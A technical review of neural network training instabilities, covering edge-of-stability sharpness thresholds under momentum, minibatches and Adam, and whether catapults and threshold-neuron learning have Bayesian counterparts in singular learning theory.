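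The pattern of oscillation also depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network on 5,000 random examples and saw clear period doubling in the sharpness. When they used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images instead, the separate values merged into dense bands. With the images, the sharpness fluctuated slowly at small step sizes, and fast oscillations appeared only as the step size grew. Convolutional networks and ResNets trained on images also showed dense bands.

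They attribute part of the difference to the inputs. Random data vary about equally in all directions, whereas images vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. Random inputs with a similarly uneven spread also produced dense bands, even in the linear network. Nonlinearity has a separate effect, because nonlinear networks showed dense bands on synthetic tasks where linear ones showed period doubling.

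The clearest two-step oscillation in a modern architecture comes from *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. It reports full-batch training of a small one-block transformer on sequences from a random process, at 56 step sizes with three random seeds. No run settled at a fixed point. The loss alternated above and below its trend at almost every step for step sizes below 0.05, and less regularly for larger ones. But the trend kept falling, so the oscillation did not hold the loss at a plateau. Two to six curvatures exceeded the threshold at once, which the one-variable theory does not cover, and the slow drift made it impossible to detect cycles longer than two steps.

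One would expect the loss to trend downward in a network with many parameters. Kalra and colleagues point out that their model has only two variables, so its loss has to oscillate along with the sharpness, whereas a real network can still make progress in its stable directions. Real networks also seem to have flat solutions, since the VGG network that Cohen and colleagues trained could finish at a threshold far below the sharpness it reached under gradient flow.

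Ghosh and colleagues suggest a further reason why lasting cycles are rare. In a deep linear network, the loss surface around a minimum curves upward or is flat, so the parameters keep oscillating and cannot escape. Nonlinear networks often end training at points where the loss still curves downward in some directions, which would allow the parameters to escape. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional test function but do not test it by removing the downward directions in a network.

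Irregular motion without a fixed cycle may be more common. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, 2025) reports that networks still learn at step sizes where small differences between runs grow exponentially. The networks reached an acceptable test accuracy fastest in that range, so chaotic training does not necessarily stall the loss. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) cites work by Kodryan and colleagues that found a "chaotic equilibrium" in networks with normalization layers, at step sizes too large to converge but too small to diverge.

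## The stability threshold under momentum, minibatches and Adam

The stability threshold is 2/η only for full-batch gradient descent without momentum, and few practitioners train networks that way. Most estimate the gradient from minibatches and either add momentum or use Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. These changes alter the threshold, the quantity that has to stay below it, or both. For example, at η = 0.01, plain gradient descent is stable at a sharpness of 150, but gradient descent with one common form of momentum is not.

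### Momentum

Polyak's version of momentum keeps a running total of past gradients. At each step it multiplies the total by a factor m, usually 0.9, adds the new gradient, and moves the parameters by η times the result.

How much this lengthens a step depends on whether successive gradients agree. If the gradient g is the same every time, the total grows to g(1 + m + m² + …) = g/(1 − m), which is 10g. At the stability threshold, however, the parameters jump from one side of the valley to the other and the gradient changes sign at each step. The total is then only g(1 − m + m² − …) = g/(1 + m). Momentum shortens precisely the steps that overshoot, so the threshold rises to

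2(1 + m)/η

Nesterov's version measures the gradient at a point slightly ahead, where the momentum alone would take the parameters. At the threshold the last move crossed the valley, so continuing it leads further up the wall, to a point 1 + 2m times as far from the floor. The gradient is larger by the same factor, and the threshold is

2(1 + m)/((1 + 2m)η)

With η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, the threshold is 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 without momentum. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the sharpness rises to these values and stays near them (recounted in Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*).

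Polyak momentum can bring on the instability in fewer steps even though it raises the threshold. While successive gradients agree, momentum covers ten times as much training time per step, so the network sharpens ten times as fast per step. If sharpness rises from near zero in proportion to training time, a run with Polyak momentum reaches its threshold in about a fifth as many steps as a run without it.

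### Minibatches and batch sharpness

In minibatch training the sharpness settles below 2/η, and smaller batches lower it further. An example with one parameter x and two training examples shows how training can be unstable below 2/η. The two losses are ½x² and ½·19x², so their curvatures are 1 and 19 and the full-batch sharpness is 10. At η = 0.15 the threshold 2/η is 13.3, and each full-batch step multiplies x by −0.5, so full-batch training converges. With batches of one example, a step multiplies x by either 0.85 or −1.85. One step on each example therefore multiplies x by −1.57, and training diverges.

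Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Write g for the gradient of one batch and H for the Hessian of that batch's loss. Their batch sharpness is

(average of gᵀHg) / (average of |g|²)

where both averages run over the possible batches. It measures how curved a batch's own loss is along the step that the batch causes, and batches with large gradients count for more. In the example it is about 19, well above 13.3.

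"Edge of Stochastic Stability" reports experiments with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet, trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size, while the ordinary sharpness levelled off lower. The paper calls this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

Changing the batch size during a run gives the best evidence that batch sharpness sets the limit. Switching to a smaller batch raises batch sharpness without changing the full-batch loss or its sharpness, and a catapult followed. Andreyev and Beneventano also prove that, on a quadratic loss, the average squared gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. The theorem does not guarantee stability below that level.

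The two 2026 papers on the subject, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* and one by Andreyev and colleagues, use a slightly different definition. They divide gᵀHg by |g|² for each batch before averaging. In the example with two training examples, this gives 10 and does not reveal the instability, so values from the two definitions are not strictly comparable.

### How far the sharpness stays below 2/η

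Andreyev and Beneventano left open what determines the level of the ordinary sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* derives it by adding noise to the cubic model of self-stabilization. In that model, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is the sharpness minus 2/η, α is the rate of progressive sharpening and β is the strength of the cubic term. The update for x becomes

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy)·x(t) − ηζ(t)

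where ζ is the random part of the minibatch gradient along the sharpest direction, with variance σ².

As in full-batch training, the sharpness stays constant on average only if the mean of x² is δ² = 2α/β. The noise now adds η²σ² to this mean at every step. To keep it at δ², the factor (1 + ηy)² must remove the same amount, so y has to be negative on average. For small y the balance is −2ηyδ² = η²σ², which puts the sharpness below 2/η by

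ησ²/(2δ²) = ηβσ²/(4α)

In full-batch training, only instability keeps the swings large enough to hold the sharpness down. In minibatch training, noise also helps keep them large, so the sharpness can settle below the stability threshold.

A batch gradient averages over b examples, so σ² and the gap should both be proportional to 1/b. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* tests this on a tanh network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01. The sharpness settled at 207.8 with the full batch, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. Over five batch sizes, the gap fell as b to the power −1.27 and the measured noise variance as b to the power −1.21. The gap was therefore almost proportional to the noise variance, as the formula predicts, and most of the departure from −1 comes from how the variance scaled with b. The gap was much larger in a convolutional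 network, where the sharpness settled at 131 with batches of 50 and 202 with the full batch.

However, the tests measure the gap from the sharpness of the full-batch run, while the formula measures it from 2/η. Measured from 2/η = 200, the tanh network's gap would be 9 instead of 17 at a batch size of 50, and negative at 1,000. The choice of baseline may partly explain why Andreyev and Beneventano, who subtracted the sharpness from 2/η, found no consistent power law in batch size.

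At a batch size of 200, the gap shrank from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02, although the formula predicts that it should grow with η when α, β and σ² are fixed. The paper attributes this to changes in α and β, because smaller steps let the network settle in a sharper region. That is plausible, but the theory's prediction for the absolute size of the gap remains untested. It requires the value of α on the constrained path that training oscillates around, whereas α was measured on the oscillating run itself and was often negative.

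An experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano casts more doubt on gradient noise as the full cause. They added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, in one case giving each parameter's noise the variance it has in minibatch training. The sharpness still rose to 2/η. It stayed lower only when they randomly reweighted the training examples, which changes the curvature at each step as well as the gradient. The formula includes only gradient noise, so it predicts sharpness below 2/η in all these cases, unless the added noise happened to be weak along the sharpest direction. In the loss with two examples, differences in curvature cause the whole instability. A complete account would probably need to include both gradient noise and differences in curvature.

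### What happens to the cycles

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* reports that in simulations of the noisy equations, the regular cycles of full-batch training disappear as the noise grows, while the mean of x² stays at δ². But the published curves are averages of 100 runs. Because the runs drift out of phase, averaging would flatten the cycles even if every run kept them.

The size of the noise is a better argument. In these simulations δ is 0.71, and a small cycle would take about 890 steps without noise. At the largest noise variance, 40, noise alone produces a typical swing of 0.63 within 100 steps. The swings therefore seldom stay small long enough to produce the quiet stretch and late spike of a full-batch cycle.

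The spikes in minibatch training come at irregular times. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments, a series of unusually steep batches occasionally made batch sharpness jump, drop below 2/η and then rise again. The timing of the next spike depends partly on which examples the algorithm randomly draws, so the period calculated for full-batch training cannot predict it.

Some runs never reach the edge of stability. When *SGD at the Edge of Stability* trained the convolutional network with cross-entropy instead of squared error, the sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105, roughly half the threshold of 200, and then fell below 20. Batch size did not affect the final sharpness.

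### Momentum with small batches

Momentum raises the threshold in full-batch training with Polyak's method, but it has the opposite effect when batches are small. For a loss with one parameter, Andreyev and colleagues derive the largest stable step size from the mean curvature a and its variance s² between batches:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + m)) + s²/(2a(1 − m))

Stability here means that the squared error, averaged over many runs, does not grow. The first term is the full-batch threshold. The second comes from the differences between batches, and momentum makes it larger. In the loss with two examples, a is 10 and s² is 81 for batches of one, which gives these limits:

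| | Full batch | Batches of one |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Polyak momentum, m = 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.023 |

Momentum with coefficient m = 0.9 nearly doubles the largest stable step size in full-batch training, but cuts it to about a fifth when each batch is a single example. Momentum stabilizes training only when successive gradients alternate in sign, so that they partly cancel. Random differences between batches do not alternate, and when they dominate, momentum acts like an increase in step size from η to η/(1 − m), which is ten times as large.

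Andreyev and colleagues found the same reversal in networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. With batches of up to 16, batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − m)/η for both forms of momentum. At η = 0.01 and m = 0.9, this level is 20, a tenth of the value without momentum. With large batches, batch sharpness approached the full-batch thresholds. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes in the broad transition between these two regimes, where neither formula predicts the level.

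Their experiments cover only small image classifiers trained with squared error. They have no theorem showing directly that batch sharpness governs stability under momentum. For small batches, they argue for this indirectly by proving that the stability condition reduces to the one for minibatch training without momentum at the larger step size.

### Adam

Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of the parameter's squared gradient. This gives parameters with small gradients a larger effective learning rate than parameters with large gradients. The larger a parameter's effective learning rate, the less curvature it tolerates before training becomes unstable.

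Let P be the diagonal matrix of these square roots. The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of

P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2)

where H is the ordinary Hessian. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, take this measure from work by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), who studied full-batch Adam at the edge of stability. The threshold is

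2(1 + m)/((1 − m)η)

which is 38/η at the usual setting of m = 0.9. The factor 1 + m is the one from Polyak momentum. The division by 1 − m arises because Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, giving each new gradient a weight of only 0.1.

Many practitioners combine Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Kalra and colleagues show that a decay of strength γ replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ in the threshold. At η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this lowers the threshold from 38,000 to 37,998.

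The threshold for preconditioned sharpness is fixed as long as η is constant, but the limit on raw sharpness moves because P depends on recent gradients. If all parameters had the same typical gradient size r, the preconditioned sharpness would be S/r and the limit on S would be 38r/η. At η = 0.001, this limit would fall from 38 to 3.8 as r shrank from 0.001 to 0.0001. Training could therefore become unstable while the raw sharpness stayed constant or even fell. In a real network, r varies from parameter to parameter, so no single value of raw sharpness marks the limit.

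### Measurements on language models

Sharpness is difficult to measure in a large language model because the usual method requires many Hessian-vector products, and fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives they need. Kalra and colleagues use a proxy called critical sharpness, which needs only the loss and is based on the search that Kalra and Barkeshli proposed for warmup. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest step size at which the optimizer's next step would raise the loss. The search finds η_c by doubling or halving a trial step size and then narrowing the interval, which takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

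For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the curvatures, each weighted by the squared gradient in its direction. It can therefore be far below the true sharpness until the gradient points mostly along the direction of highest curvature. Kalra and colleagues saw this in a fully connected network trained with the full batch. Its sharpness rose gradually, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to the threshold. The jump came from a change in the gradient's direction, but someone who tracked only critical sharpness could mistake it for a sudden change in the loss surface. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually.

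They then trained GPT-style transformers to predict the next token of web text, using Adam with weight decay and three step sizes. They could still compute preconditioned sharpness directly in these models. It fell during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose again when the step size decreased. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern at somewhat lower values. Language models can therefore also train at the edge of stability with minibatches and a realistic schedule.

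The largest model they examined was OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, using published checkpoints from throughout its training. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose for the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and during a further stage on 50 billion. Kalra and colleagues call this the first evidence of progressive sharpening at such a scale. The step size decreased for nearly all of that time, which raised the stability threshold. The curvature could have risen because training was at the edge of stability and followed the threshold upward, or because the network was sharpening well below the threshold. Distinguishing the two would require measuring preconditioned sharpness or raising the step size from one of the checkpoints.

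## Why no change in the posterior matches these events

Chen and colleagues propose a general link between training and the posterior, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." Here α and β are regions of parameter space, each around a critical point of the loss. The antecedent is a Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions.

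Chen and colleagues add that "there is no *necessary* relation" between the two kinds of transition. For example, the posterior moves from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, but training never did. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the opposite direction, that a transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior. It is also fairly easy to satisfy, because β only has to overtake α in the posterior, and a third region may be ahead of both.

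### What the hypothesis covers

Chen and colleagues checked the hypothesis on the drops they had recorded in the autoencoder. One drop led from a square with one extra positive bias to the 5-gon. The free energy formula predicts the matching Bayesian transition near n = 380, or n = 327 without the constant terms. They also found likely antecedents for most of the other drops. For two drops between variants of the 4-gon, the predicted crossing came at so few examples that small errors in λ or the constants could remove it, so they call those cases inconclusive.

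If the drops in a series have antecedents in the same order, and the constants do not change, each drop must also lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before. The drop to the 5-gon lowers the loss by 0.018 per unit of λ, and the next drop, to the 5⁺-gon, lowers it by 0.005.

A dynamical transition starts near one critical point and ends near another, and most instability events do neither. A catapult at the start of training begins at random weights, where the gradient is usually large. At the edge of stability, the parameters oscillate around a path that keeps descending, while in a lasting cycle they oscillate around a single minimum. These events fall outside the hypothesis, so they cannot refute it.

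A catapult set off late in training is harder to exclude. Raising the step size when a network is already close to a sharp minimum can make training leave that minimum and settle at a flatter one with the same loss. Chen and colleagues assume that a dynamical transition lowers the loss, which this move does not do, but both minima are critical points, so it is close enough to their definition to be a useful test.

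### The missing step size

The posterior weight of a parameter, φ(w)·exp(−nL(w)), does not depend on the step size. A Bayesian transition happens at a critical n, whereas an instability happens when the step size η times the sharpness reaches 2. Halving the step size therefore moves the instability but does not change the posterior. Lee and Lee conclude that the sharpness rises only if the effective step size is small enough to allow it, and nothing in the posterior corresponds to that condition.

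In ordinary training the dataset is fixed, so neither its size n nor the posterior changes during the run's spikes and plateaus. Comparing training steps with dataset sizes is therefore a modelling choice. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* presents it as one. It models the optimizer's path with an idealized Bayesian process, derives predictions, and tests them on real networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* does the same for agents that learn from rewards.

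The step size η does not appear in the posterior, but that alone does not show that no change in the posterior matches these events. The step at which training leaves a saddle depends on η and on how close to the saddle training started. Neither quantity appears in the posterior, yet such moves can have antecedents. The hypothesis matches regions, not times, so the test is whether the regions before and after an instability change order in posterior probability as n grows.

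A critical dataset size also does not prove that an event is Bayesian. Cohen and colleagues found that networks trained on more data reached a higher peak sharpness. At a fixed step size η, spikes might therefore appear only when the dataset is large enough for the peak to exceed 2/η. Changing the step size would shift that threshold but would not move a Bayesian transition.

For two regions, write ΔL, Δλ and Δc for the differences in loss, learning coefficient and constant term. Their free energies are equal where

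nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

and Chen and colleagues count a transition as predicted only if this equation has a positive solution. When the loss falls and the constants are equal, λ has to rise. When the loss and λ are both unchanged, only Δc is left, and it does not depend on n. The region that is ahead then stays ahead. For a catapult between minima of equal loss, the outcome depends on whether λ changes.

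### The learning coefficient in the catapult model

The two-layer network of Lewkowycz and colleagues is simple enough for us to answer this question exactly. We derive the calculation below from the model's definition; it is not a published result. Every example has input 1 and target 0. The width is h, because n now stands for the number of examples. The output is f = u·v/√h, the loss is f²/2, and the curvature is K = (|u|² + |v|²)/h.

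The loss is zero wherever u·v = 0. Take any such point except u = v = 0. The gradient of f has length √K there, which is not zero, so of the 2h independent directions exactly one changes the output and raises the loss. The loss stays below a tolerance ε as long as |f| is below √(2ε), which is a layer around the solution set with thickness

2√(2ε/K)

The layer's thickness is proportional to ε^½, so λ = ½ at both sharp and flat solutions. At any tolerance ε, a solution 16 times as sharp has a layer a quarter as thick.

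Integrating exp(−nf²/2) across the layer gives the free energy of a small patch of the solution set:

F = ½ log n + ½ log K + terms that contain neither n nor K

The remaining terms account for the area of the patch and the prior density on it. For patches of equal area and prior density around the end points of the two worked runs at width 100, the first two terms come to:

| Solution | K | λ | n = 100 | n = 1,000,000 |
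|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the catapult | 0.18 | ½ | 1.45 | 6.05 |
| Without a catapult | 2.98 | ½ | 2.85 | 7.45 |

The difference is 1.40 in both columns, so the flatter patch has about four times the posterior mass of the sharper one at either dataset size. Flatness affects the posterior, but its effect does not grow with more data.

Published results agree with this. Lau and colleagues quote the standard expansion of the free energy for a minimum that curves upward in every direction. The Hessian contributes half the log of its determinant, which does not grow with n. The ½ log K above is the same term for a single direction. Lau and colleagues also give Miki Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks, which yields λ = ½ at every width h when the layer sizes are 1, h and 1 and the target function is zero.

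Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) defines as the lowest of the local ones. The formula therefore confirms that the minimum is ½, and the layer argument shows that all solutions with non-zero weights attain it. The remaining solution, u = v = 0, must also have a coefficient of ½. Its coefficient can't be lower than the global minimum, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the coefficient of an area is the smallest local coefficient inside it. Since every neighbourhood of this point contains other solutions, whose coefficient is ½, its own can't be higher.

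Width 1 is a partial exception. The solution set is then two lines that cross at u = v = 0, and the low-loss volume near the crossing has an extra logarithmic factor. This factor lowers the free energy there by log log n, so the flattest region's posterior mass grows relative to the other regions, but very slowly. It only triples as n goes from a hundred to a million examples.

A symmetry argument gives the same answer and extends to other networks. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. Doubling u and halving v is such a change. It preserves the output, so the two solutions must have the same λ even though K differs. Similarly, in a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number gives solutions that compute the same function with the same λ but very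 different sharpness. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relies on the same invariance when it introduces the local coefficient.

### The posterior over curvature

The terms left out of the table can outweigh the curvature, so they need checking too. Lewkowycz and colleagues draw the initial weights from a standard normal distribution. With that distribution as the prior, one can work out the posterior over K for every n.

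Before any data, hK is a sum of 2h squared normal variables, so it has a chi-squared distribution with 2h degrees of freedom. With unlimited data, the distribution is chi-squared with 2h − 2 degrees of freedom. Restricting the weights to u·v = 0 removes one degree, and the other is lost because the layer of weights near u·v = 0 is thinner where curvature is high. For finite n, the posterior lies between these two distributions.

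At width 100, the average K therefore moves from 2.00 with no data to 1.98 with infinite data, and the standard deviation of K stays at about 0.20. The distribution has a single peak at every n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* characterizes a first-order (abrupt) transition by a posterior with substantial mass in two separate regions, but this posterior never has two such regions.

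The catapult even moves the network away from most of the posterior mass. A typical network starts at K = 2, and at η = 1.5 it can settle only where K is below 1.33. Solutions that flat make up about 0.01 per cent of the posterior at any n, but training reaches them within tens of steps.

λ is also ½ for any nonzero target y, because the solutions then satisfy u·v = y√h and the gradient of f is never zero on them. This includes the loss with the lasting cycles, (uv − 1)²/2. The minima along its curve uv = 1 differ in sharpness, but the leading terms of the free energy are the same at all of them.

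Lewkowycz and colleagues also consider inputs with d entries and many examples. If the inputs vary in all d directions and the best linear fit is not zero, the same reasoning gives λ = d/2 at every solution, which again agrees with Aoyagi's formula. The result can fail in nonlinear networks, where the number of directions that change the output may vary between solutions. A ReLU unit that is off for every example contributes no such directions, so an overshoot that switches units off could lower λ.

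### Minibatch noise as a temperature

In minibatch training, random gradients keep the parameters moving around a minimum. Over time, their positions form something like a posterior, a distribution whose spread depends on the step size η. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) cites Mandt, Hoffman and Blei's *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

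The correspondence is easy to derive for one direction with curvature a and gradient noise of variance σ². The variance of the position settles at

ησ² / (a(2 − ηa))

Now take a tempered posterior, which replaces n by nβ, where β is an inverse temperature. Along the same direction it has variance 1/(nβa). The two are equal if

nβ = (2 − ηa)/(ησ²)

Well below the stability threshold, this is about 2/(ησ²). Halving the step size then has the same effect as doubling the number of examples.

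Cutting the step size could in principle cause a kind of Bayesian transition, so a loss drop after a cut may sometimes have a Bayesian counterpart. Regions A and B from the invented example are equally favored near n = 350, which corresponds to η ≈ 0.0057 if σ² is 1 in every direction. Under that assumption, a cut from 0.01 to 0.002 raises the effective number of examples from 200 to 1,000, and the long-run distribution moves from A to B. Training would still have to get from one region to the other, which might take far longer than the run.

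Such a transition is not an instability, however. It depends on ησ², so a larger batch shifts it to a larger step size, and full-batch training has no noise to cause it. Lewkowycz and colleagues stress that the catapult occurs even with the full batch. The comparison also fails where instability begins, because the effective number of examples falls to zero as ηa approaches 2, and beyond that point no stationary distribution exists on a quadratic loss.

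Noise does change the curvature in the catapult model, but not as a temperature would. Suppose that the targets vary randomly around zero and that their average over a batch has variance s². Once the fluctuations of f have settled, the update equations multiply K at each step, on average, by about

1 − 2η²s²/(h(2 − ηK))

With h = 100, η = 0.1 and s² = 1, K halves roughly every 6,000 to 7,000 steps and keeps falling towards zero, even though the threshold is 20 and training is stable. In the tempered posterior with the normal prior, the average K stays near 2 at every temperature. The long-run distribution of minibatch training in this model is therefore not a tempered posterior.

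### Samplers that also diverge

Algorithms that draw samples from the posterior have a stability limit of their own. In the Langevin sampler behind λ̂, the gradient steps on nβL have size ε/2 and the noise has variance ε. Without the noise, this is gradient descent on L with η = εnβ/2, so it becomes unstable where the sharpness exceeds

4/(εnβ)

Lau and colleagues report that when ε is too large, λ̂ is too high or the sampler diverges. A reader might conclude from this that the posterior has an edge of stability after all.

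The limit on step size is a property of the sampler, not of the posterior. Traditional sampling methods add a test that accepts or rejects each proposed step. This fully corrects the error from the finite step size, so the target distribution is the same at every ε. A sampler that diverges has failed to measure the posterior. Gradient descent isn't meant to sample from a target distribution, and its path is what we want to explain.

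### A posterior with the threshold built in

One can also make the posterior depend on the step size η by choosing a prior that is zero wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The step size is then a setting of the prior. Chen and colleagues mention a separate class of phase transitions, in which the posterior jumps as such a setting changes.

In the catapult model at width 100 and η = 0.5, the prior excludes K above 4. The original posterior had almost no mass there, so it barely changes. At η = 1.5, the prior excludes K above 1.33, which removes nearly all of the original posterior. The remaining mass is concentrated just below the cutoff, on average about 0.04 below it, which resembles the edge of stability. However, the change happens gradually as the cutoff moves through the bulk of the distribution, and the number of examples doesn't affect it.

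The construction fails for the catapult itself. In the worked run at η = 1, the cutoff is 2 and the restricted posterior is centred near K = 1.8, but training ended at K = 0.18. Litman describes the catapult phase in real networks as an initial fall in sharpness, followed by progressive sharpening that brings it back to 2/η. A restricted posterior might therefore describe such networks later in training, but it would give the right sharpness only because its cutoff comes from the theory of gradient descent.

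### Step size and estimated λ in a real network

The calculation for the catapult model doesn't settle whether large steps lead real networks to solutions with a different λ. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) says that the type of solution training finds depends mainly on the step size. Lau and colleagues tested how step size affects λ̂ by training a ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, batches of 512 and no momentum. They used five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2, with five random seeds per setting. Each run lasted 30,000 steps, and they estimated λ̂ every 1,000 steps.

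Runs with larger steps had lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached about zero in most runs. The pattern was similar with momentum. On its face, this is evidence against extending the result for the catapult model to real networks.

The lower λ̂ at larger step sizes does not show that instability lowered λ. Lau and colleagues did not report the sharpness, so we can't tell which runs reached the stability threshold. All runs had the same number of steps, so those at η = 0.2 covered 40 times as much training time (step size times number of steps) as those at η = 0.005. Larger steps also amplify minibatch noise. In a separate experiment at a constant step size of 0.01, smaller batches lowered λ̂ too, which suggests that noise is at least part of the cause.

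The estimator may contribute to the pattern. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the true λ of this network is unknown, so they cannot calibrate the estimates. They used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 1/log n, and kept the last tenth of each 3,000-step chain. With these settings and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the sampler is stable up to a sharpness of about 4,300. The training thresholds in these runs lie between 10 and 400, so an unstable sampler is an unlikely explanation.

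Chains that are too short are a more serious concern. A direction in which the loss is quadratic should contribute ½ to λ̂ whatever its curvature. The sampler starts at the solution, however, and takes a long time to spread out along shallow directions. With these settings, a direction of curvature a contributes about

½(1 − e^(−2.6a))

This comes to 0.46 for a curvature of 1, 0.12 for 0.1 and 0.01 for 0.01. A flatter network can therefore get a lower λ̂ even if its true λ is the same. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the loss stops rising. They chose the sampler's settings in a calibration run, but then used those settings for every step size in the comparison. The size of the bias depends on how many directions have curvatures of about 1 or less, which they did not measure.

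*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) raises two further problems for language models. The theory behind the estimate requires a local minimum of the population loss, the expected loss on new data, and a trained language model is unlikely to be at one. Researchers have also hardly studied how the choice of β affects the estimates. The first problem applies to any network during an instability, because its parameters are swinging across a valley. It is therefore safer to compare λ̂ before and after the event than to measure it during the event.

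Suppose nevertheless that large steps lead to solutions with lower λ and the same loss. The free energies then differ by Δλ log n + Δc, which can change sign as n grows. If the flatter region has a λ lower by 1 and a constant higher by 5, the posterior favors it over the sharper region once n exceeds e⁵, or about 148. The posterior would then move to a simpler solution as the data grow, whereas it usually moves to a more complex one. A catapult between these regions would have a Bayesian antecedent.

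### The version of the claim that holds

An instability may thus sometimes connect two regions that exchange posterior mass. No proof rules this out for nonlinear networks, and the ResNet results give some reason to suspect it. The posterior contains no step size, but this does not distinguish these instabilities from the escape from a saddle, where it is equally true.

If the solutions before and after an instability have the same loss and the same λ, the leading terms of the free energy never switch from favoring one to favoring the other as the dataset grows, so the event has no Bayesian antecedent at that level of the theory. The catapult model meets this condition at every width. If λ differs, an antecedent may exist, but the dataset size at which it occurs depends on the loss, λ and constants of the two regions, and doesn't indicate the step size at which training will become unstable.

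To find out which case applies to a real network, one could train it twice with the full batch, from the same initial weights and for equal training time, once with the step size above the threshold and once below. If λ̂ still differed between the two solutions with sampling chains several times longer, the difference would be hard to attribute to noise or to the estimator.

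## When an instability changes what the network learns

If an event in training has no counterpart in the posterior, it can be dismissed as an artefact of the step size only if training would have reached the same function without the instability. To test this, one can compare the run with a control that starts from the same weights but takes steps small enough to stay below the stability threshold.

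The comparison can have three outcomes. If the instability was a passing disturbance, the two runs compute the same function again once the spike is over. If it changed the timing, the control learns the same function earlier or later in training, or learns parts of it in a different order. If it changed the solution, the control never learns that function, however long it trains.

The catapult in the two-layer network with target 0 disturbs training temporarily but does not change the function the network learns, because every solution outputs zero for every input. Larger networks can usually fit the training data with many different functions, so an overshoot could move training from one to another.

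### Threshold neurons

The clearest case of a change of solution comes from Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*. In their task, each input is a list of d numbers containing Gaussian noise. One entry, chosen at random, also carries a positive or negative signal, and the network has to report its sign. The network has only three parameters:

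f(x) = a⁺·Σ ReLU(xᵢ + b) + a⁻·Σ ReLU(−xᵢ + b)

When the bias b is zero, noise from every entry gets through and adds up. A negative bias works as a threshold. At b = −2, for example, a ReLU unit blocks about 98 per cent of the noise values but still responds to a signal of 3. Ahn and colleagues call a unit with a negative bias a threshold neuron.

They trained this network with d = 200, a signal strength of 3 and 300 examples, starting from b = 0. All runs covered the same training time. At η = 0.000025 and 0.00025, the bias barely moved. At η = 0.0025 it fell noticeably, while the loss went up and down and the sum of the output weights swung widely. Test accuracy increased with the step size, and the behaviour changed abruptly near η = 0.0006.

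To explain the change, Ahn and colleagues derive a simplified model of early training called the mean model. With many noisy entries, the noise contributes nearly the same amount to the output for every example. The output is then roughly A·g(b), where A = d(a⁺ + a⁻) and g(b) is the average of ReLU(z + b) over standard normal noise z. The two labels are equally common, so the best constant output is zero, and training pushes A towards zero. Since g(b) is always positive, A = 0 is a minimum for every value of the bias b, so the minima form a line along which only the bias varies.

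Near this line, each step multiplies A by

1 − ηd²g(b)²/2

At b = 0, g is 1/√(2π), and the factor reaches −1 at the critical step size

η = 8π/d²

For d = 200 this is 0.00063, which agrees with the experiment.

Below the critical step size, training stays close to gradient flow, which conserves a combination of A and b. If A starts at 1, the bias ends at about −0.000008. The gradient is zero there, so longer training would not lower the bias further. Above the critical step size, A overshoots, and the swings can die out only if g(b) shrinks. Each step lowers the bias until the factor is above −1 again. At η = 0.0025, this requires a bias below about −0.49. Ahn and colleagues prove that the final bias is close to zero below the critical step size and clearly negative above it, provided A never lands exactly on zero while it is still unstable.

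In the mean model, crossing the threshold changes the solution, but the posterior has no matching transition to leading order. All the minima have the same loss, and near each of them the loss rises in proportion to A². By the same argument as for the catapult model, λ is ½ along the whole line. The leading terms of the free energy therefore never favour one bias over another. The instability still determines which bias the network learns, so an event can be more than an artefact even if it has no Bayesian antecedent at this level.

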